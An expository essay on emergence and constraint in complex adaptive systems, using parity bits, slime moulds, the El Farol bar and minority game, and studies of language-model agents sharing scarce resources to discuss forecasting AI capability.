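# Constraint and emergence in complex adaptive systems, and what they imply for the growth of AI capability

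## What complex adaptive systems, emergence and constraint are

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to results. Markets, ecosystems and industries are common examples. *Emergence* occurs when the whole system has organised properties that its parts lack. A *constraint* is anything that reduces the states or changes open to the system, such as a scarce resource or a rule. Although a constraint removes options, it sometimes brings about organised behaviour that was absent before. Artificial intelligence (AI) now develops under many constraints, from scarce chips to legal caps. When does a constraint produce something new, and does knowing the answer improve forecasts of AI?

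### One definition, three candidates

John Holland, a computer scientist who helped found the field, describes complex adaptive systems in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) as having large numbers of components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. He lists four features, all of which can be seen in a grain market. Traders act at the same time, and each bid is a signal to the others (parallelism). They follow rules such as buying when the price falls below some level (conditional action). They combine familiar routines into plans, so they don't need a separate rule for every situation (modularity). A trader who keeps losing money drops the rule that caused the losses (adaptation). Adaptation is difficult because profit or loss comes at the end of a long chain of decisions, and it is rarely clear which early decision was responsible. Holland calls this the credit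 assignment problem.

Three quite different things in AI could claim the name, and they do not fit it equally well.

One is a single AI model during training. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) lists such models beside organisms, brains and economies as systems that adapt or learn. A network has many parts that interact and change in response to error. But a parameter is a poor example of an agent, because the network adapts as a whole and its parameters don't adapt on their own. A single procedure, backpropagation, works out from the model's overall error how to change every parameter, and the changes stop when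 training ends. In Holland's own computer models, credit moves locally instead, with each rule passing credit to the rules that supplied its input, as firms pay suppliers.

A group of AI agents is the next candidate. Each agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks in several steps and exchanges messages with the others. Agents may also affect one another through shared surroundings, as when one edits a file that another later reads. Ants do this with pheromone trails, which steer other ants and mark where the food is, as Fromm notes in *Ten Questions about Emergence*. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that in some groups of agents, shared conventions formed spontaneously and minorities shifted them. It is doubtful whether such groups adapt. If developers leave the parameters fixed while the agents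 interact, the group can store what it learns only in its messages and notes.

Of the candidates, the AI industry best fits the definition of a complex adaptive system, because developers, chip makers, power companies, investors and regulators all react to one another. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, find nonlinear growth, feedback loops and cascading effects in AI systems and their surroundings. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) adds that a complex adaptive system co-evolves with the regime that governs it, so the system keeps changing as regulators work on it. Classifying the industry this way does not by itself let us predict what it will do. Applying a finding about one candidate to another also requires an argument. For example, evidence that a small parameter count limits a network does not show how a chip shortage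 limits a firm.

### Weak and strong emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) distinguishes two meanings of "emergence". A high-level phenomenon is *strongly* emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is *weakly* emergent when those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level.

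His example of the weak kind is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The glider is a five-cell shape that travels diagonally across the grid under these rules. The rules contain nothing about travel, but anyone can derive the glider by hand from them and a starting position.

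What counts as "unexpected" depends on the observer, and Chalmers accepts that emergence is partly psychological. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives a definition that doesn't depend on an observer. On his account, a property is weakly emergent when it can be derived from the microscopic facts only by simulation, which means working through every intermediate step. An eclipse a century away is not weakly emergent in this sense, because a formula can predict it without working through the years between.

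Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, while Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science. People forecasting AI capability don't need to settle this disagreement. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that strong emergence does not apply to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. A trained model is a finite list of numbers and a known sequence of arithmetic, so whoever runs it has derived its behaviour. A researcher who calls an AI ability unpredictable should therefore mean only that nobody has a short cut that avoids simulation, which here means training the larger model. A forecast is an attempt to get the answer without doing that training.

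### Two meanings in use

Complexity scientists ask more of emergence than surprise. They want a shorter description of the system that still predicts it. The step that produces one is *coarse-graining*: replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables. Krakauer and colleagues use the example of a fluid. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Write $x_t$ for the full microscopic state at time $t$ and $X_t$ for the summary. The summary does its job if, at least approximately,

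$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, x_t) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$$

The summary "screens off" the details, meaning that the details don't improve the forecast for someone who already has the summary. This definition does not require a sudden change.

The machine-learning meaning is different, and it rests on some vocabulary about scale. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model; it grows with the number of parameters and with the amount of text. *Loss* is the error that training reduces. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69; at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates loss to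 model size, data or training compute. For compute $C$ a common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of compute removes and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to past models. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. Gains of this sort are smooth and rather dull, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes loss as following a predictable power law across scales.

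Performance on particular tasks can look much less smooth. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition became the standard example. In the figures Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

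Addition meets the machine-learning definition. Whether it meets the other one is impossible to say from the scores, because they carry no information about how the network produces its answers. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program which works only when complete also leaps from failure to success, at the moment somebody adds the last control loop, and no one would call that emergence. Physics has its own version. When water boils its density drops abruptly, but McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, observes that liquid and gas differ only in degree: a suitable path of pressures and temperatures leads from one to the other with no jump anywhere. (Researchers also dispute whether the jumps in language models survive a finer measure of success.)

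OthelloGPT may be an example of emergence in the complexity-science sense, and identifying it involved no comparison between small and large models. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found inside it what appeared to be a compressed representation of the board. However, Krakauer and colleagues cite a later study that described the same internals as a large "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence that the network relied on its board representation to be weak. Fluids are therefore a safer example of a coarse-grained description without a jump.

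Berti and colleagues agree with the complexity scientists that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They also note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested for an internal mechanism. It is therefore safest to use *emergent ability* only in the machine-learning sense and to read a report of one as a report about scores.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

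Krakauer and colleagues explain why it is so hard to tell whether a language model shows the stricter kind of emergence by distinguishing where a system's structure comes from. In *knowledge-out* emergence, complex structure arises from simple, near-identical parts that follow simple rules. For example, quartz produces a voltage under pressure, a collective effect of silicon and oxygen atoms that no one designed or selected. In *knowledge-in* emergence, the system takes in structure from a rich environment, as organisms, economies and language models do, and every part may carry its own history of adjustment.

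If human text already contains a fairly complete account of the world, a large enough AI model could in principle match that account piece by piece. It would then be highly capable without a compressed internal model of the world, so high capability alone doesn't prove that an AI model has one.

Not everyone classifies neural networks this way. In an early note reprinted in his 2002 paper, Chalmers treats them as a model case of getting something for nothing, since simple units combine in simple ways. He contrasts them with conventional software, whose complexity the programmer puts in. CSET likewise stresses that people design only the network's basic structure and its training algorithm. The disagreement is about what counts as a part. An untrained unit is simple, but a trained unit has parameters that were individually adjusted using a good deal of the training text. Treating the trained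 units as the parts is more useful for forecasting, because forecasters want to predict the abilities of the trained network.

### Resource limits and rules

Constraints come in two kinds. Resource limits restrict how much agents have of something, such as chips, electricity, data or time, while rules restrict which actions they can take, whatever resources they have. Agents can economise on a scarce resource, buy more of it or find a substitute. When they face a rule, they can comply, look for a way round it or try to get it changed. The two kinds often occur together, as when a rule against exporting chips leaves buyers abroad with a shortage.

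Holland's work contains small examples of both scarcity and rules as constraints. His simulated agents have reservoirs, the equivalent of food or shelter, that drain at a constant rate. When one runs low, a signal appears that can trigger different behaviour, so scarcity provides information as well as limiting the agent. His example for rules is chess, which has fewer than a dozen rules, yet players have kept finding new strategies for centuries. One of the patterns he names is the pin. A piece between its own king and an enemy rook, for example, cannot leave the line, because players may not expose their own king to attack. Without that rule, this kind of pin and the plans players build on it would not exist. An *enabling constraint* is a constraint that makes possible some coordinated behaviour that would not otherwise occur.

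Many limits slow a system down without enabling anything, while others reorganise it. Coarse-graining suggests a way to tell them apart. If the system's state has changed but the old summary description still predicts its behaviour, the limit has only slowed it. The limit has reorganised the system if that description fails and a different one is needed.

A toy model of a supply chain, built by Moran and colleagues and described by McKenzie, shows that tightening the same constraint can either have a small local effect or change how the whole system behaves. Each firm keeps a buffer of spare time, $B$, to absorb late deliveries. Above a critical value, $B_c$, delays die out. Below it, they accumulate until they disrupt the whole system, and close to it they come in avalanches of every size. Trimming the buffer may therefore cause only slight local delays, while another trim of the same size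 moves the system into a different regime if it takes $B$ below $B_c$. The new regime in this model is worse than the old one, which shows that reorganisation is not always an improvement.

The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud's model of collective choice, which McKenzie also reviews, adds the effect of imitation. Each person $i$ chooses between two options, $S_i = +1$ or $-1$, and the pull towards the first is

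$$U_i(t) = f_i + F(t) + \sum_j J_{ij} S_j(t-1)$$

Here $f_i$ is personal inclination, $F$ is a public incentive and $J_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$'s last choice. When imitation is weak, a gradual cut in the incentive produces a gradual fall in the number who choose $+1$. When imitation exceeds a threshold, the same gradual cut has little effect for a long time, and then the majority collapses. Restoring the old incentive does not bring the majority back; $F$ has to rise well past the point where the collapse happened. A second sign of reorganisation is therefore that lifting the limit fails to undo it. Both models are deliberately minimal. They show that such thresholds can exist, but not where a real industry stands relative to one.

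The first test also applies to a scaling law. If a laboratory gets half the chips it wanted, it can train a model with a somewhat higher loss, and the fitted curve gives an estimate of how much higher. In that case, the shortage has slowed the laboratory down. If the shortage instead leads its researchers to a training method that the old curve doesn't describe, it has changed how the laboratory works, and anyone still extrapolating from that curve will misjudge the next model. A better curve would be evidence about the method, but loss figures, like the addition scores, can't show whether the resulting model has any new internal organisation.

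## How a constraint can create order

Three bits are enough to show a limit producing organisation, and with so few parts one can count everything. The example comes from the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam (2004), in *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so without any rule the three have eight possible states. Bar-Yam's rule allows only the states with an odd number of 1s, which leaves four equally likely ones:

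001, 010, 100, 111

### Three bits and one rule

Each bit is 0 in two of these four states and 1 in the other two, like a fair coin. Any two bits take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each, like two independent coins. Someone who sees only one or two of the bits therefore has no sign that a rule exists. Yet any two bits determine the third. If they are 0 and 1, the third must be 0, and if both are 1, the third must be 1.

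Entropy, written $H$, puts numbers on this. It measures in bits how much information it takes to identify a system's state, and for equally likely states it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. The rule cuts it from $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits to $\log_2 4 = 2$. The information that two bits $a$ and $b$ share is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$I(a;b) = H(a) + H(b) - H(a,b) = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$$

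The same subtraction for all three bits gives a quantity called total correlation:

$$T = H(a) + H(b) + H(c) - H(a,b,c) = 3 - 2 = 1$$

So the whole contains one bit of dependency, and no pair contains any of it.

Comparison with other small systems shows how odd this is. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, use four of them. (Their parity system requires an even number of 1s, but swapping every 0 with a 1 turns one version into the other and changes none of the figures.)

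| System | Entropy of the whole | Information shared by pairs | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent bits | 3 | 0 for every pair | 0 |
| Two identical bits and a free one | 2 | 1 for the identical pair, 0 for the others | 1 |
| Parity rule | 2 | 0 for every pair | 1 |
| Three identical bits | 1 | 1 for every pair | 2 |

The second and third rows have the same entropy and the same total correlation. A researcher who checks the parts two at a time will find the dependency in the second row but miss the one in the third. *Computationally Tractable Pairwise Complexity Profile* (2012) acknowledges that its method, which estimates a system's structure from pairs, cannot distinguish the parity system from three independent bits.

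Allen and colleagues also discuss the information common to all three bits, which is negative. Adding the entropies of the single bits, subtracting those of the pairs and adding back that of the whole gives $3 - 6 + 2 = -1$. The result is negative because any two of the bits share no information while the third is unknown, but share a full bit once it is known, since each then determines the other.

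Pushing the bits can reveal the constraint, while watching only part of the system cannot. Something outside the system can't flip a single bit, because that would leave an even number of 1s, but it can flip two at once. Bar-Yam notes that an experimenter who pushes one bit and ignores the others will find that it sometimes moves and sometimes doesn't, depending on whether something else pushed another bit at the same moment.

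The rule is also useful for detecting errors in computer data. Two bits carry the message, and a third, called a parity bit, makes the number of 1s odd. If noise flips any one of the three, the number of 1s becomes even, so the receiver can detect the error. Without the rule, every corrupted string would be another legal message, and no error would be detectable. The rule is a small example of an enabling constraint. It reduces the capacity of three bits to two bits of message, but makes error detection possible because half the states are illegal.

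### Where the lost freedom goes

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), thought of organisation in the same way. He considered parts organised when what one does depends on what the others do, which rules out some combinations of their states. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, defines the amount of constraint as $C = V_{max} - V$, where $V_{max}$ is the variety a system could have and $V$ is the variety it does have. $C$ is 1 bit for the parity rule when variety is measured as entropy.

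Not every constraint organises anything, however. Suppose that instead of the parity rule someone fixes the first bit at 0. Four states remain (000, 001, 010 and 011), and $C$ is again 1 bit. But the other two bits are still independent of each other, and total correlation is zero. The two cases come apart if we split the loss of entropy in two:

$$3 - H = \Big(3 - \sum_i H_i\Big) + \Big(\sum_i H_i - H\Big)$$

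Here $H_i$ is the entropy of bit $i$ alone. The first bracket is the freedom that the parts lost individually, and the second is total correlation. Fixing a bit puts the whole loss in the first bracket, while the parity rule puts it all in the second.

In *Context Changes Everything* (2023), the philosopher Alicia Juarrero develops a similar distinction, which the biologist Lila Gatlin drew in the 1970s. A *context-free* constraint affects each part regardless of what the others are doing, as a container's walls affect the molecules of a gas. A *context-sensitive* constraint makes one part's options depend on another's state. English spelling has both kinds: E is more common than Z everywhere, while U is nearly certain only after a Q. Only context-sensitive constraints make parts depend on one another, which is also why Bar-Yam finds no strong emergence where constraints act on each component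 separately.

Juarrero proposes that constraints act in sequence. Enabling constraints first link separate things, constitutive constraints then keep the resulting whole together, and these in turn become governing constraints that regulate how it behaves. The parity system illustrates only the first step, because the bits do nothing to maintain the rule. In Bar-Yam's account, the environment selects the allowed states.

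The parity example is also extreme because its rule creates no correlation between any two variables. Bar-Yam offers a fixed budget as a social counterpart, since a department that wants more money must find another that will take less. Suppose that four departments each gain or lose one unit and the total may not change. Six of the sixteen arrangements qualify, and in four of those six any two given departments move in opposite directions, so the budget rule does create a correlation between pairs. Most real allocation rules are probably more like the budget than like parity, and so easier to detect from partial data.

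### Several levels at once

The three bits change only when something acts on them. The philosopher Jonathan Lawhead (2015), in *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems*, extends the idea to systems that keep changing. He treats each possible state as a point in a space and the system's history as a path through it. Any regular pattern in that path is a constraint, because it excludes other paths. The same system can have several such spaces. A scientist can describe a brain by the positions of its molecules, the firing of its neurons or the information its regions process, and will find different patterns in each description.

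Lawhead calls a feature emergent if its appearance significantly alters how the system changes at several of these levels. For example, patting your head while rubbing your belly is difficult because of habits of movement, which we would normally describe at the level of behaviour, but those habits also make some sequences of neural firing hard to reach. Lawhead gives no measure of "significantly", so two people who agree on all the facts about a system could still disagree about whether one of its features is emergent.

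Bar-Yam separates emergent constraints from boundary conditions. If the three bits are part of a much longer string, a boundary condition restricts attention to those three but lets them take any values, so flipping one of them always gives an acceptable state. Under the parity rule, flipping one bit of an acceptable state always breaks the rule. The distinction is less clear in physical objects. Bar-Yam's list of collective constraints includes vibrating systems with fixed boundaries, such as a guitar string, where holding the two ends restricts the motion along the entire length. The distinction seems to depend on whether a condition ties the parts inside to one another, which a condition at the edge can do.

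Lawhead also complains, with some justice, that writers on complexity use "order" and "organisation" interchangeably. He uses "order" for a property of a state. A crystal is highly ordered, with low entropy and a regular structure, but it responds to most disturbances by not changing. Organisation concerns how a system can change, and it consists of many compatible patterns at different levels. An ant colony that a digger has just torn open is disordered but still organised, because its castes keep their different roles. Uniform hydrogen gas at low entropy has order but very little organisation. A fall in entropy is therefore poor evidence of organisation, as the example of the frozen bit suggested. The "order" that a useful constraint creates is what Lawhead would call organisation.

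### Constraints that maintain one another

Someone has to build the circuit that enforces a parity rule, but organisms have no such builder. Two accounts from theoretical biology try to explain how organisms' constraints arise without one.

In *Incomplete Nature* (2012), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon starts from the point that getting work out of energy takes constraints. Fuel burned in the open air only warms its surroundings, but in a cylinder the hot gas can expand in only one direction, so it pushes a piston. Making the cylinder also takes work. Some patterns do form without a builder. A thin layer of liquid heated from below can settle into a regular array of circulating cells, but these vanish when the heat stops, and they don't help to sustain the heat.

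Deacon next imagines a molecular system that he calls an autogen. A set of chemical reactions produces catalysts that speed up one another's production. A by-product of the reactions assembles itself into a shell, which stops the catalysts from drifting apart. If the shell breaks where raw materials are available, the reactions start again and produce a new one. Each process supplies the limit that the other needs. This thought experiment shows that the idea is coherent but leaves open whether life began this way. Lawhead objects that Deacon treats constraints as mere boundary conditions. The objection would be fair if the shell only enclosed the catalysts, but it also affects how often they meet and so changes what happens inside.

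Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio defined this mutual support in *Biological Organisation as Closure of Constraints* (2015). They call something a constraint if it affects a process but stays unchanged by it over the time the process takes. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and remains intact. Over a longer period the enzyme wears out, and another process has to replace it. A set of constraints has *closure* when each member depends on another member for its upkeep and also helps to maintain another.

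A living cell is an example of constraints that maintain each other. Its enzymes steer the reactions that produce the lipids of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for those reactions to run. The cell is an open system in the physicist's sense because matter and energy constantly pass through it. The closure lies only in how the enzymes and membrane help maintain each other. Experiments can test this claim. If a drug blocks an enzyme that makes lipids, the membrane should eventually fail to grow or repair itself, even though the drug doesn't act on the membrane directly.

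One of Ashby's own arguments seems to rule this out. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises a 1962 paper in which Ashby denied that any system organises itself. Ashby defined a system's organisation as the rule that takes its present state to its next one. If the rule appears to change with the state, the true rule is a more complicated one that has not changed. If an outside input changes the rule, the system has not organised itself, and counting the input device as part of the system only brings back the first problem.

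The argument is valid for that meaning, but Shalizi doubts that most people use "self-organisation" that way. Lawhead doesn't. He calls a system self-organised when some or all of its emergent constraints come from feedback loops inside it. A cell's chemistry can follow the same laws throughout while the pattern a biologist would use to summarise it changes completely.

### Kim and the redundant cause

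A constraint on the whole that explains what a part does could be a cause in its own right or just a convenient name for what the parts are doing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued for the second view, with mental states as his main case. Suppose a pain appears to cause a wish for relief. The pain and the wish each depend on a brain state, so to cause the wish, the pain would have to cause the brain state underlying it. But the brain state underlying the pain is already a sufficient physical cause of that later brain state. The pain therefore contributes nothing as a cause, unless the later brain state has two complete causes, which would be a strange thing to say of every thought anyone has. As Lawhead describes Kim's position, talk of higher-level features is shorthand for functional relationships between lower-level ones.

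Lawhead and Bar-Yam reply that the parity rule acts on bits but does not reduce to them, because no list of facts about single bits or pairs contains it. The rule restricts which combinations can occur without pushing anything. Juarrero likewise holds that constraints have effects without being "forceful causes".

This reply is effective against the view that only the properties of separate parts matter, but less so against Kim, who allowed relations between parts from the start. Something physical, such as a circuit, must enforce the parity rule, and a complete description of the bits and the circuit would predict every failed flip. Bar-Yam mentions impurities in a solid, whose interactions follow from their positions only once the description includes the surrounding material, which takes part in them. Parity is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense either, since anyone with the list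 of four states can derive all its properties. *Emergence in Dynamical Systems* (2013) criticizes the New England Complex Systems Institute, where Bar-Yam works, more broadly for studying weak emergence while often giving the impression of something more.

A better reply is to use a weaker sense of "cause". *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby's textbook, gives the test that people use on the switches in an unfamiliar room, which is to change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the light responds. By that test the parity rule makes a difference, because removing it lets single flips succeed. Kim could accept this and add that removing the rule means altering some circuitry. He would be right, but an engineer can still know what will happen to the flips without knowing how the circuit is built. Forecasters don't need to settle the metaphysical question of whether the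 rule is also an extra cause.

### Yudkowsky and the empty word

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argues that calling intelligence "emergent" explains nothing. Someone who learns that intelligence emerges from the firing of neurons can make no new predictions. Shortening the claim to "intelligence comes from the firing of neurons" removes no content, and replacing "emergent" with "magic" leaves the speaker's curiosity about as satisfied as before. He accepts saying that something emerges *from* a particular mechanism, provided that the speaker goes on to describe the mechanism.

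This is a fair criticism of how people often use the word "emergent." Telling someone that the third bit's value is emergent doesn't help them guess it. They can work it out from the other bits if they know that only states with an odd number of 1s can occur, a rule that doesn't mention emergence.

Shalizi's notebook *Emergent Properties* responds with a definition of emergence that a system can fail to meet. One set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set and can be predicted more efficiently, with efficiency defined by information theory. Shalizi reports a proof that thermodynamics emerges from statistical mechanics in this sense for a simple gas. But calling variables emergent in this sense doesn't identify the mechanism, so a constraint explanation still has to meet Yudkowsky's demand by naming the constraint.

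### What a constraint explanation has to specify

Identifying a constraint requires a baseline of possible states. The Principia Cybernetica Web notes that an observer recognises a constraint when they find fewer states than are logically possible, or fewer than they had *hypothesised*. Nobody disputes that three bits have eight possible states, but there is no agreed list of what could have happened in an economy or a research field, so a writer who imagines a long enough list can find constraints anywhere.

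The explanation must also specify which states or changes the constraint excludes, what enforces it, and which parts it should make dependent on one another. It then predicts that removing the constraint should remove that dependency. Observation alone may not be enough to check this. In a ten-bit parity system, any nine bits look perfectly random, so a study that omits one bit would detect no dependency.

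If the explanation uses a summary description, one can also measure how badly the summary fails. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, define an error for this purpose:

$$\varepsilon = \sup_{x} \lVert \pi(D(x)) - \Psi(\pi(x)) \rVert$$

Here $x$ is a detailed state, $D$ moves it forward one step, $\pi$ summarises it, and $\Psi$ is the proposed rule for moving the summary forward. We can get the next summary by applying $D$ and then summarising, or by summarising first and then applying $\Psi$. The error is the largest gap between these two summaries over all starting states (strictly, the smallest number that no gap exceeds). By the earlier test, a constraint has reorganised the system if it makes a previously small error large.

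A constraint does not always help. Li and colleagues distinguish constraints that are too strong, too weak or misaligned, and the error-detecting code illustrates the last two. A rule that forbids only the state 000 is too weak. It leaves seven legal messages, which noise can change in 21 ways by flipping one bit, and the receiver can detect only three of those errors. A rule that fixes the first bit at 0 is misaligned, because it reduces capacity as much as the parity rule does but reveals errors only in the first bit.

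A stricter rule, requiring all three bits to be identical, lets the receiver detect two errors as well as one, but the three bits then carry only one bit of message. If only one state is legal, the receiver can detect every error, but the bits carry no message. Total correlation rises and then falls as the rule tightens, from 0 with no rule to 2 bits when all three must match and back to 0 when only one state is legal.

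Li and colleagues take their examples from engineering. In one, drones under very strict avoidance rules all swerve together at a fallen tree and fail to cover their area. In another, a manufacturing platform raises the efficiency of each factory separately, and deliveries across the whole supply chain become slower. They present these as illustrative stories assembled from published work, and say that their small pilot experiment does not test their hypotheses. They also have no general formula for how strong a constraint should be, and the parity code suggests why one would be hard to find. Parity works well where errors are rare and come singly, but it would miss nearly all errors on a line where noise tends to flip bits in pairs.

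## How scarcity changes the behaviour of a population of agents

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* spends most of its life as separate cells that crawl through the soil eating bacteria. The cells interact little while food lasts, but when it runs out, up to about 100,000 of them gather into a single body. The gathering depends on a chemical signal that each cell both detects and repeats, with no cell leading the others.

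A starving cell switches on the genes for making and sensing a small molecule called cyclic AMP. A few hours later, some cells begin to release it in pulses, roughly one every six minutes. A neighbour that detects a pulse crawls towards the side where the concentration is higher and releases a pulse of its own. It then stays unresponsive for a few minutes, which stops the signal from travelling back the way it came. The signal spreads outwards as a wave while the cells move inwards. Between waves, an enzyme breaks down the leftover cyclic AMP so that the next wave has a clear direction. The cells merge into streams and then into a mound, which becomes a crawling slug a few millimetres long. About a fifth of the cells die to form a stalk, and most of the rest become spores, which can stay dormant until food returns.

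Hunger reorganises this population of cells as well as slowing it down. Biologists can no longer predict what happens next by counting independent cells, and need to describe the population in terms of waves and streams. If food arrives early, the cells go back to living separately, but food can't revive a stalk. Hunger only triggers the reorganisation, which depends on a signal, receptors and an enzyme that had already evolved. Without these, the cells would starve separately.

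### El Farol and the minority game

People competing for places in a bar have no signal of that kind. The economist W. Brian Arthur described their problem in 1994, using the El Farol bar in Santa Fe as his example. Suppose 100 people decide each week, all at once, whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know past attendance but not one another's plans. No shared forecast can work, because all 100 go if everyone expects 40 people, and nobody goes if everyone expects 90.

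Arthur gave each simulated person several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance never settled, but it averaged about 60. Over time, about 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast attendance above 60 and the rest forecast attendance below it. This split arose without anyone arranging it, because if too many people had relied on low forecasts, those forecasts would have failed and people would have stopped using them.

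In 1997 two physicists, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, reduced the problem to the *minority game*, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. An odd number of agents, $N$, each choose side 0 or side 1, and those on the smaller side win a point. The agents know only which side won in each of the last $m$ rounds, so there are $2^m$ possible histories. A strategy is a fixed table with one choice for each history. With $m = 2$, for example, a table might assign side 1 to the histories 00 and 11 and side 0 to 01 and 10. Each agent receives two random tables at the start and keeps them. After every round it raises the score of each table that would have picked the winning side, and it then uses the table with the higher score.

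Let $A(t)$ be the number of agents on side 1 minus the number on side 0 in round $t$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $A$. Two ratios describe the game:

$$\alpha = \frac{2^m}{N}, \qquad \text{scaled variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Agents who flip coins have a scaled variance of 1. A lower value means more even splits and so more winners. With 101 agents, at most 50 can win a round, and if they all flip coins, an average of between 46 and 47 win.

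Simulations by Robert Savit, Radu Manuca and Rick Riolo (1999) showed that the scaled variance depends on memory and population almost entirely through $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, agents crowd together. With a memory of two rounds there are only 16 possible tables, and 101 agents hold 202, so there are about 13 copies of each. If side 1 wins after some history, every table that prescribes side 1 after that history gains a point. When that history recurs, many agents follow those tables, crowd onto side 1 and lose. The scaled variance rises well above 1, so the agents do worse than they would by tossing coins.

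The scaled variance falls to a minimum far below 1 near $\alpha = 0.34$, because the agents' tables now differ enough that a group drawn to one side roughly offsets another group drawn to the other. At large $\alpha$ the tables have so little in common that the agents' choices are almost unrelated, and the scaled variance rises back towards 1. For 101 agents the best number of histories is about $0.34 \times 101 \approx 34$, and the nearest power of two is 32, which corresponds to a memory of five rounds.

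| Memory of 101 agents | Histories | $\alpha$ | Compared with coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 4 | 0.04 | Much worse |
| 5 rounds | 32 | 0.32 | Much better, close to the minimum |
| 6 rounds | 64 | 0.63 | Better, but past the minimum |
| 10 rounds | 1,024 | 10.1 | About the same |

The minimum marks a *phase transition*, a qualitative change in a system's organisation when a control variable passes a critical value. The last $m$ outcomes carry information about which side will win next only above the critical ratio, and the agents can't fully use it because their tables are fixed. For this one toy system, there is a formula for how tight the constraint should be, and the best setting lies between the loosest and the tightest.

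The physicist Andrea Cavagna found in 1999 that the variance stayed almost unchanged when he gave all the agents the same made-up history instead of the true one, so the actual past hardly matters. The memory limit sets how many different signals the whole population can react to together. The game also does not model a resource that becomes scarcer, since just under half the agents can win however long their memories are.

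### Language models competing for places

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models on a small version of the El Farol problem. In each round, three or four agents chose whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They knew the number of players, the capacity and recent attendance. A request scored +1 if demand stayed within capacity and −1 if it didn't, and holding back scored the reverse. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent. Four agents choosing by coin flip would overload it 31.25 per cent of the time (5 of 16 outcomes). As Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the gap between large and small models is weak evidence about size, because the 43 runs also differed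 in the personalities described in the prompts and in how much randomness the experimenters added.

To study the effect of scarcity, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the capacity $C$ of a resource from one to six for a population of seven agents. The agents ran on very small, old models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model received recent attendance as a string of digits and gave probabilities for the next digit. Outside code used these to calculate how likely it was that there would be room. An adjustable number set how far the agent followed that forecast or acted against it. In the more sophisticated versions, the agents used different models and changed this number after losing.

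The result reversed at about $C/N = 0.5$. Simple coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads when there were places for fewer than half the agents, but the diverse, adaptive agents hardly ever overloaded the resource when there were places for more than half. Johnson concludes that whether sophistication helps depends on the ratio of capacity to population. That may be right, but the coin-flippers had a considerable advantage because the experimenter had weighted their coins to match the capacity exactly.

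The agents formed "tribes" only in a version with an extra rule that made them join others of similar disposition. In that version, when the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of rounds, while the resource overloaded in 91.5 per cent. Holding back counts as a win whenever there is an overload, so at least about nine tenths of those wins must have come from staying away, not from using the resource at everyone else's expense.

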